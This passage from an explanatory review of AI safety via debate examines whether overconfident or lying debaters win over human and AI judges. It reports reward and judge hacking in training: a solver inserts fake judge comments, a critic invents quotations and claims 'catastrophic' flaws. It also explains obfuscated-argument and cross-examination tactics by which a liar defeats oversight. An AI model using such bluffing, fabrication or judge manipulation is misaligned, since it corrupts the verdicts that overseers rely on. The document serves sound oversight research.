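| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

The smallest model in the table, Gemma, went from answering most questions correctly to doing no better than chance. It evidently could not tell a well-written case for a falsehood from a well-written case for the truth.

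To imitate judges who start out mistaken, the researchers also told models to hold a general belief, which was true for half of them and false for the other half. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one, but people with mistaken general beliefs improved from 20% to 44%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been obeying the first instruction.

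Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. Results from one AI judge therefore don't represent AI judges in general, and a test of stated confidence would need to include several judges.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' answers might correct for one judge being misled. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The group members never met, since the researchers formed the groups afterwards from individual answers. Group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave 65%, the best result of any method they tried with people.

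Simple probability accounts for a gain of this kind. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. But if a liar's certainty leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy further, to 35% with three judges and 29% with seven. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but a confidence heuristic that they share would push them all toward the same one.

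Weighting votes by confidence carries a further risk. If judges take on the confidence of the debater they side with, as people did with advisers in the alien-betting experiment, votes for a debater who claims 99% will count for more. Confidence weighting worked in this study, but its debaters did not state different levels of confidence.

Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. Participants who talked in small groups after the debate were right 63% of the time before talking and 62% after. Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because panels sometimes abandoned a true belief that most members had started with.

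The AI panels also offer a small test of whether the surer party prevails, although the parties here were judges, not debaters. Judges who held the minority answer after the debate were far more likely to change it than judges in the majority (54% against 5% when the panel had to agree). Minority judges who began with the true belief were slightly more confident than those who began with the false one (82 against 79 points) but gave way more often (29% against 21%), though the difference in how often they gave way could be due to chance. There is no sign that extra confidence helped a correct minority win the others over. The number of judges on each side seems to have mattered more.

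In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their answer about twice as often when they were right as when they were wrong (17% against 9%). In panels that mixed different models, they gave it up more often when they were wrong (28% against 11%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned varied personalities, so it is unclear whether the models or the personalities made the difference. Against a confident liar, the useful variety would be in how judges respond to confidence, which this experiment did not measure.

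### Arguing for what the debater believes

All these experiments assign one side the true answer and the other a false one. But a debater can be wrong without lying, and a model assigned the correct answer might have chosen the other one on its own. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate being wrong from lying by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They measured each model's prior belief by asking it every question five times and taking its most frequent answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which a model's answer changed, leaving 145 of 300.

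Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debated these questions in pairs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the position they had favoured beforehand. If models argue less convincingly against their own view, a liar is at a disadvantage even when the judge cannot check any claims.

The handicap may have another explanation. The judge was also a language model, presumably trained on much of the same text as the debaters, so it may have shared their leanings and found the positions they believed more plausible from the start. A direct test would need judges whose own views on the question differ from the debaters'. The researchers told each debater that the judge had the opposite outlook, but they instructed the actual judge to be objective.

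A model may argue more confidently when it defends the answer it would have given anyway, and that confidence might help persuade the judge. The study measured which side won and which arguments another model preferred, so it cannot separate the effect of confidence from the effect of better reasons.

Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the position the debater favoured and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. These were not the arguments that won, but a judge that rewarded clear writing would have leaned toward them.

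When models could choose which side to defend, they tended to abandon their earlier view and pick the side that would appeal to the judge described to them. If debaters can choose their answers, there may be no one arguing from belief, since both may prefer whatever the judge seems to want.

In the 2025 experiment, speaking second was also a large advantage when debaters took turns. The second speaker sees the other side's latest argument and has the last word, which an AI judge seems to reward. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with people, who favoured the first speaker even though the second had the last word there too. Simultaneous statements remove the second speaker's advantage, but the honest debater must then wait a round to say that a claim of 99% is impossible.

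## Does training on judges' verdicts teach debaters to overclaim?

In the experiments so far, nobody trained the debaters on judges' verdicts. Under the 2018 proposal, the verdict is the reward, so training strengthens whatever a debater did before it won. A debater could learn to overclaim this way without planning to deceive. If judges reject answers more often when they contain "I'm not sure", training will gradually remove the phrase. Whether debaters learn to overclaim therefore depends first on how judges respond to such phrases.

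### The price of "I'm not sure"

Developers often use an AI model as the judge because it is fast and cheap. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that holds an answer constant and changes only how sure it sounds. In one part, five AI judges marked answers to factual questions as right or wrong. Each answer appeared plain, with a phrase such as "I am confident that", and with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges also saw the correct answer, so the wording should have made no difference. The table shows how many of 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

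| AI judge | Plain | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most of the judges liked plain wording best and hedged wording least, though GPT-4-turbo slightly favoured hedges here. The preference for plain wording over emphatic wording does not help an honest debater, because a debater that is 70% sure and says "The caretaker locked the door" without a hedge also overstates its confidence.

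A judge could reasonably treat a hedge as a sign that an answer is wrong, and hedging did lower GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers from 17.9% to 11.4%. But it lowered acceptance of right answers by 19 percentage points. At these rates, if a model's answer is 70% likely to be right, GPT-4o would accept it 70% of the time in plain wording and 55% of the time with a hedge. If the answer is only 30% likely to be right, GPT-4o would accept it 40% of the time in plain wording and 30% with a hedge. Plain wording is accepted more often however unsure the model is, so a model rewarded by this judge would learn never to hedge.

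The second part of EMBER is closer to a debate. The judge saw an instruction with one right and one wrong response, and had to pick the right one. With plain wording on both sides, GPT-4o was right 93.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90.3% when the right response hedged and the wrong one sounded sure, and rose to 94.8% when the researchers swapped the phrases. The same swap raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 52.2% to 89.4%. This resembles the missing test of stated confidence in debate, except that each side gave a single answer and could not object to the other's.

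The bias can also reverse which of two models a judge prefers. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's responses, this fell to 22.8%.

Newer judges do better on a similar test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 pairs of answers so that the wrong one used phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the right one used phrases such as "It is possible that". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99.0% of the time. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, did so 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. But the questions have clear factual answers, which a strong judge may already know. Yin and colleagues also report accuracy only for the rewritten pairs, so some of the errors may not be due to the wording.

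Invented evidence lowered accuracy far more. When the wrong answers cited made-up studies and institutions, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma, whose result was roughly chance. A debater rewarded for winning could therefore learn to invent sources to support its claim of 99% confidence.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measured the effect of confident wording more directly by making one of two candidate answers more assertive. With ordinary prompting, this raised the AI judges' probability of choosing that answer by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Another prompting method cut the shift to 2 points or less. Even a few points matter in training, because the reward consistently pushes debaters toward assertive wording over a very large number of debates.

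Newer judges are not clearly less likely to change their verdicts overall. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias, including signs of authority, and counted the verdicts that changed beyond what chance would explain. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

### Human raters with and without the answer

EMBER also tested people. Nine annotators judged 100 answers, each seeing one version of the wording. They were right 87.3% of the time with both plain wording and confident phrases, and 87.0% with hedges. They could consult the correct answer, and Sah and colleagues likewise found that confidence made little difference when people could see the truth. The result is weak evidence about raters who have nothing to compare an answer with.

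Those are the raters who matter in a debate whose claims the judge cannot check. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a method from Zhou and colleagues to measure how much native speakers rely on model answers that express different degrees of certainty. People relied too much on overconfident answers in every language studied. Models also follow each language's habits for expressing certainty. Strong expressions made up 80% of GPT-4o's certainty wording in Mandarin and 42% in English, while weak expressions made up 59% in Japanese. A hedge may therefore signal less doubt in Japanese than in Mandarin, in which case a rater who takes hedges at face value in both languages will misread one of them.

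Developers who train models on such ratings may reward certainty before any debate begins. Leng and colleagues found that training on human preferences makes models more likely to express high certainty even when they are wrong.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Debaters may also become more confident just by arguing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models debate six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100, and if one debater becomes more confident after reading the other's case, the other should become less confident.

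| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model, told they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, with each side's bets shown to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

In the first condition, the two closing bets added up to about 167 on average. Telling the models that their chance was 50% corrected the average opening bet, but bets still rose after that. When the models were asked to consider how they might lose, their bets rose by 3 points over a debate, from 67% to 70%. This helped more than telling them that the opponent was very skilled.

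The bets measure how strongly debaters expect to win, not how sure they are that their claims are true. A debater could be 70% sure that the caretaker locked the door and 90% sure of convincing the judge. Prasad and Nguyen also could not tell which debaters had good reason to expect a win, because the AI models they used as a jury often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier verdicts. That doesn't weaken the main result, because bets that average 83% on both sides must be too high whoever wins.

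This looks more like bad calibration than overclaiming. The opening bets were almost the same whether or not the opponent would see them, so they show no sign of general bluffing, though the models gained nothing by bluffing. When the models' private reasoning named a number, they bet a different one in 20% of public bets and 18% of private ones. The drift is a problem even for a debater with no wish to deceive. Such a debater might start at 70% on the storeroom question and sincerely reach 80% after making its case, with no new evidence, much as some people came to believe the essays they had written about their own test scores.

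Does greater confidence help one model persuade another? In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answer 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and gave its confidence, and the other criticised the answer. If they disagreed, they argued for up to two more rounds, and either could change its position. There was no judge, and the researchers knew the right answers.

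Both models were more likely to give way when the opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert say it is unclear whether the confidence score itself persuaded the models or whether the more confident opponent had better arguments. Qwen3 was slightly more confident than DeepSeek-R1, was more often right and argued more directly, so any of the three could explain why DeepSeek-R1 gave way to it. The researchers also told the first speaker to be more self-confident, so the scores don't measure how confident the models would say they were without that instruction.

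The study also found that the more confident model doesn't always win. In 577 cases, debate corrected a first speaker that was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84% to 89% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78% to 87%. But the models could work through the causal problems themselves, and so find the error in a confident argument. They were generally about as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones, so a judge who couldn't work through the problem would have learned little from their confidence scores.

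### A critic rewarded for saying no

Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment here that trains debaters on verdicts, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. One debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem. The other, Bob, criticises the solution, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The researchers sampled the judge eight times per debate. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The same model played both debaters, and training changed only that model, not the judge.

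They studied judge hacking, in which a model learns to win approval in ways that do not make its answers more correct. For comparison, they trained Alice alone on the judge's verdicts. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

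With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up instead of falling.

| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

This is good evidence that an opponent can limit one kind of judge hacking. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

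Bob's behaviour is more worrying. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. That version still became as adversarial as the one told to attack, because Bob's reward rose only when the judge rejected Alice. He found skipped steps and unjustified claims, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

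Bob's bluffing was worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Bob then easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply improved the verdicts, but she also began using capital letters and accusations. Of all the training experiments, this one comes closest to having a judge who cannot check claims, and both debaters responded by becoming more emphatic.

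The team limited Bob's criticism to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticism and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of current debate training unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit stops a debater from winning by length, but it doesn't prevent overclaiming, because a claim like "99% certain" takes only two words.

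Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth, and they do not regard his lies as a failure in themselves. They plan to deploy only Alice's first answer, so in their view Bob can overclaim freely as long as his attacks make her more accurate. That is reasonable if the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones despite his bluffing. But Alice's first answer also expresses a level of confidence, and the training seems unlikely to protect an honest hedge there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that Alice must present an overwhelmingly convincing solution, and Bob can quote any doubt she admits against her. The two also share weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so habits learned in Bob's role might affect Alice. Kenton and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, so neither effect is established.

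In a further experiment, the team kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Bob made slow progress, although a version of Bob trained to classify the solutions directly learned to do so accurately. The ability to recognise a right answer can therefore be separate from the skills that win debates, even in mathematics.

Another group trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the other group to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. In both experiments the judge could in principle check the mathematics, and the answers became more accurate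 even though the critic did not become more honest.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Training is expensive, so some researchers imitate it with best-of-N optimisation, generating many arguments and keeping those the judge scores highest. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, with 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism. A weaker judge scored the results.

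On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the most effective criticisms did not improve accuracy more than using ordinary ones did, but the experiment was too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Selecting outputs this way may also miss some kinds of judge hacking, because reinforcement learning can discover tactics that a model would almost never produce by chance.

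Arcadia Alignment did not measure stated confidence. It told the critic "Do not hedge", forbade it to concede that a solution was right, and made the solver defend its answer under the same rule. Because both sides had instructions to sound sure, the experiment cannot show whether selection favours overclaiming.

One published pair of criticisms suggests what moved the judge. Both attack the same wrong formula for the average length of a random walk, and both call it "almost certainly wrong". The first tries several small cases and finds that each seems to fit the formula, and the judge then gives the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The second claims that in one case the formula gives 6 and the correct value is 4, and the judge's estimate falls to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The walk starts in the middle of three points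 in a row, takes one step to reach an end, and needs four more on average to reach the other end. The formula does fail in this case, but the judge reached the right verdict because of a false number that the critic stated with complete certainty and the judge could have checked.

Overclaiming sometimes backfired in these debates. The researchers turned off the critics' private reasoning to save money, so critics often announced a flaw, discovered mid-argument that it wasn't one, and moved on to another. Arcadia Alignment reports that by the time such a critic found a real mistake, its earlier false claims had made the judge suspicious. A critic that reasons privately can hide its failed attempts, so the judge loses this reason to distrust it.

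*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate gives more accurate verdicts to use as rewards, but it does not train any model on them. In its debates, critics could agree with a solution or attack it. The tasks were programming and visual puzzles, and the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the verdicts' score on a standard accuracy measure by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no reliable difference in the other two.

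In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two failures, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarised it, and it checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a judge that cannot check claims always has to treat them as testimony, as the judge did in the two failures. The study doesn't list stated confidence among its measures, so it doesn't show whether a more confident critic discouraged checking.

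### Why mathematics and code may not be a guide

Higher accuracy in these experiments does not mean the debaters learned to state their confidence honestly. Suppose a judge recognises the right answer by itself in 70% of debates and sides with the more confident debater in the rest. The table shows how often a debater wins against an opponent who gives the other answer, both with this judge and with one that can never recognise the right answer.

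| Debater's answer and manner | Judge recognises the right answer 70% of the time | Judge never recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and surer than the opponent | 100% | 100% |
| Right, but less sure | 70% | 0% |
| Wrong, but surer | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong, and less sure | 0% | 0% |

With the first judge, a debater gains 70 points by being right and 30 points by sounding surer. Training on this judge's verdicts would make debaters more accurate but also teach them to overclaim, and a study that measured only accuracy would count this as a success. With the second judge, a debater gains points only by sounding surer. Real judges are less extreme and have opinions of their own, but the less they can check, the more they resemble the second judge.

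Kenton and colleagues' experiment with deliberately misleading debaters shows how much the effect of training depends on whether answers can be checked. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction until she solved the problems about as well as before. They suggest this happened because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong solution. No debater can solve the storeroom question, so the easiest way to win there is to say whatever the judge finds convincing. They warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

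These experiments add to the problem by keeping the judge fixed during training. If the judge starts out preferring unhedged claims, it keeps that preference however much the debaters exploit it. Updating the judge would require someone to know which of its verdicts were wrong.

A judge that can check a claim may still not rely on the check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that inspected a database after a transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. With a false note added from an "expert" who had supposedly screened the work, the judge still failed it, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. This is only one example, and the note relied on authority rather than stated confidence, but it suggests that results from checkable tasks may be too pessimistic about what a more careful judge could do, as well as too optimistic about uncheckable tasks.

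Developers could try adding a penalty for false confidence to the reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) outlines one that subtracts the gap between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper notes that this requires the correct answer, which is usually missing in open-ended tasks. The formula also has a flaw that other formulas avoid. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% loses 0.42 on average, while one that reports 100% loses only 0.30. Even if every correct answer were known, this penalty would teach a debater to report 100% when its honest confidence is 70%.

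Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose studying tasks without clear answers by using a more powerful AI judge, which takes no part in training, as a stand-in for the truth. This could work when a claim is too hard for the weaker judge but not for the stronger one, such as a diagnosis from a difficult X-ray. When the evidence is lost, the stronger judge knows no more about what happened than the weaker one. If it also prefers the more confident debater, overclaiming would look like an improvement.

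## Can cross-examination and judging rules make overclaiming costly?

Training pushes debaters toward whatever wins, so one remedy for overclaiming is to change what wins. The rules Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 make it harder to win by sounding sure, because a debater has to break its case into specific claims and answer questions about them. The team aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

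### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

A debate has several rounds, and each follows the same steps.

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their side with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
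4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The team had no rule for choosing it, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.
5. When the rounds run out, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the debate.

Every detail that makes the storeroom liar's 99% sound justified also gives its opponent something to attack. Suppose the liar supports the 99% by claiming that the caretaker was careless and that a delivery driver found the door open at six that evening. The honest debater objects that there was no delivery. If the liar concedes, only the caretaker's carelessness supports its 99%. If it challenges the objection, the whole debate is decided by whether the delivery happened.

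The attack fails if the judge cannot tell whether there was a delivery. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, adding rounds reduced over-fitting to the judge, but a judge could in principle check the paper's tasks, such as programming. In the storeroom case, the honest debater needs a way to test the delivery story using only what the liar says about it.

### Questioning an earlier copy

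The 2019 team introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the trapped air, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning answered the latest objection, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick.

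Under cross-examination, a debater puts a short question to a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot choose the meaning that would best defend it. The questioner may ask about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copies consistently say "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from that claim to the overflow. If their answers differ, it shows the judge two that conflict.

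A debate about prime numbers shows how this traps a liar. The liar says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It claims that five of them are up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy of the liar whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, the claim of two is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it does, the liar has counted 5 twice.

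A judge can notice a contradiction in a story it cannot check. Suppose the honest debater asks ten copies of the storeroom liar what the driver was delivering. If the liar has not settled this, each copy has to invent an answer. If the copies choose independently among four equally plausible answers, the chance that all ten agree is about 1 in 260,000. When one copy says the driver's only parcel contained paint and another says it contained chairs, the judge can see the conflict without knowing anything about the delivery.

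*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler form of cross-examination, in which one language model made a factual claim and another questioned it for up to five turns, without any reference text, before ruling the claim correct or incorrect. One model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage, but answered Hymenaeus when the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was. Across several sets of questions, the examiner caught over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. On one set of trivia questions, 23% of ChatGPT's claims were false, so at the reported rates an examiner would reject about 200 of 1,000 such claims, and 160 of those would be false.

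This is good evidence that questioning can expose errors without outside documents, but the examiner knew more about its subject than the storeroom judge. It was a language model that knew a good deal about Greek gods, and in some tests it was the same model as the one it questioned. The models being questioned were also mostly making mistakes rather than lying, so they had no reason to keep a false story consistent.

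### Where a consistent lie escapes

A liar can work out its details before the debate starts, so that all ten copies say the driver was delivering paint. Barnes and colleagues hoped that such a liar would still lose, because an honest debater can attack the flaw in a fixed story. That works in the iceberg example, where physics rules out any consistent false account, but a lie about a paint delivery that nobody recorded can be consistent.

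A liar can also avoid giving details. "The caretaker was careless, and I am 99% sure he left the door open" gives a cross-examiner almost nothing to contradict, and ten copies of the liar will all repeat the 99%. Cross-examination therefore penalizes invented evidence more than invented certainty. A debater trained under these rules might stop mentioning the driver but still claim to be 99% sure.

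The honest debater may have more trouble staying consistent than the liar. If its copies separately estimate the chance that a door is locked, they might say 65%, 70% and 75%, and the liar can show the judge the two that differ most. If an honest debater gives a careless answer 5% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one such answer about 40% of the time. A judge who sees only the answers the opponent selects cannot tell an occasional slip from a story that keeps changing, though it could if it saw all ten.

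The honest debater's best question may be why the liar is so sure. The rules also let the judge treat as true anything both debaters accept. So if the liar cites the caretaker's habits, and both debaters accept that nobody saw the door that evening, the judge can conclude that the evidence doesn't support 99% confidence. This works only if the judge knows roughly how much such evidence can prove.

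Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination has no stable best strategy. Each debater does best if its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent cannot predict them, and the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it. They did not know how this would affect training.

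### Lies, evasion and "I don't know"

Under the 2020 rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then look for a lie instead of weighing two whole cases, and a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that it lied or misled. This could protect an honest debater who says 70%, because stating a sincere estimate is not lying, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. But the storeroom judge still doesn't know which of the two numbers is sincere.

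The assumption will often be false, especially early in training, when both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time, however the judge treats two liars. They were less sure that a system would learn to be honest, because the judge might not reward a debater for being less dishonest. For example, a debater who is 70% sure has lied whether it says 75% or 99%, so it may gain little by moving closer to the truth. A commenter on their post replied that the debater who lies less often will usually get caught later, which gives it some advantage, as long as judges do not dismiss small lies as irrelevant.

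A dishonest debater can also avoid lying by not answering. The rules allow its opponent to quote an evasive answer to the judge as evidence of bad faith. But the judge may also mistake an honest "I don't know" for evasion. For example, nobody knows whether the caretaker was in a hurry that evening, so an honest debater should say that it doesn't know if asked.

A judge can tell an honest "I don't know" from a dishonest one by looking at what the debater does next. Barnes and colleagues say that a debater who avoids committing to a claim should not be able to use that claim later, because its opponent can show the judge the earlier answer. An honest debater who doesn't know whether the caretaker was in a hurry will not argue from it. A liar who says "I don't know" and later relies on the caretaker's hurry has contradicted itself, and the judge can see this without evidence about the evening.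 If the opponent also says it doesn't know, the judge can accept that the fact is unknown and has no reason to penalize either debater.

The test fails when a debater is sure of its conclusion but doesn't know anything specific. An expert might say, "I have strong evidence, but I cannot explain why it is so." The team excluded such questions, including the one about the slinky. The storeroom question has a similar problem, since the honest debater has some evidence that the door is locked but no chain of reasoning that shows it. The evidence may also overlap, for instance if three reports of the caretaker's careful habits all come from one neighbour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

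### Exact totals against estimates

A liar can sometimes win under these rules even when the judge can check the final claim. In a counting problem from Barnes and colleagues, for example, the debaters can count exactly in small ranges of numbers but can only estimate in larger ones, except for one large range whose exact total they happen to know.

Suppose this total is 10,000, and the liar claims 10,064. It must now say how many are in each half. It estimates about 5,000 for each, so it adds 32 to both and claims 5,032 each. The honest debater knows the total is 64 too high, so at least one half must be wrong, but it doesn't know which. It can only object to one half at random, and the liar then splits that half in the same way.

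The table shows what happens if an estimate's typical error is the square root of the count, as is common when counting things scattered at random.

| Splits so far | True count in the disputed range, on average | Liar's average excess | Typical error of an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 64 | None (total known) |
| 1 | 5,000 | 32 | 71 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 16 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 8 | 35 |
| 4 | 625 | 4 | 25 |
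| 5 | 313 | 2 | 18 |
| 6 | 156 | 1 | 12.5 |

The liar's excess halves with each split, while the typical error of an estimate falls by only about 30%, so the lie gets harder to detect. After six splits, the liar is wrong by about 1 in a range where the honest debater's estimate is typically wrong by 12 or 13. After ten, the original excess of 64 is spread over 1,024 ranges. The last round decides the debate, and the judge can count the numbers in the last range exactly. But the liar's claim about that range is correct roughly 15 times in 16, so the liar usually wins.

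A liar always lost this counting game when both debaters could count perfectly, but when the debaters' abilities are limited, the liar wins by stating exact numbers it doesn't know. The honest debater could also state exact half-totals, but that would be overclaiming. If the true halves are 5,040 and 4,960 and it claims 5,000 for each, both claims are false, and its opponent might expose either.

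### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano call the general problem obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that a conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps in the long argument for it are flawed. The honest debater can say only that there is a flaw somewhere. Buhl and colleagues treat this as the main way that debate could fail to match the result of a full examination of the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the honest debater can do no better than guess at random, and calls the problem an area of active research.

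The team ran into this problem when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong but could not find the error.

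Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building such arguments. Suppose the door was locked and the honest debater knows it. The liar claims that the caretaker had the key with him, and that if he had the key, the door was open. In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if he had the key, the second claim is false, and if he didn't, the first is. Exactly one claim is false, but nobody knows whether he had the key, so nobody knows which.

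The liar can defend each claim with two more, chosen in the same way, so that only one of the four is false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false. Even if the judge could check any single claim, an honest debater who had to pick it at random would expose the flaw in only about one in a thousand debates.

An honest argument can also be long and fragile, and a liar can make the same complaint about it, as in the example of the number with unknown factors. The judge then hears one debater say a flaw is unlikely and the other say it is likely, and must again compare two stated confidences. In two partly expanded honest arguments, each already about 30 steps long, the largest disagreement over any final step was between about 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano say a judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of such a step to side with the honest debater, which is probably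 too much to ask.

Small doubts add up in a long argument. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. A liar can therefore defeat a true conclusion by expressing modest doubt about every step, without claiming 99% confidence in anything. The honest debater is the more confident one in this case, so a judge who had learned to distrust certainty would be even more likely to side with the liar.

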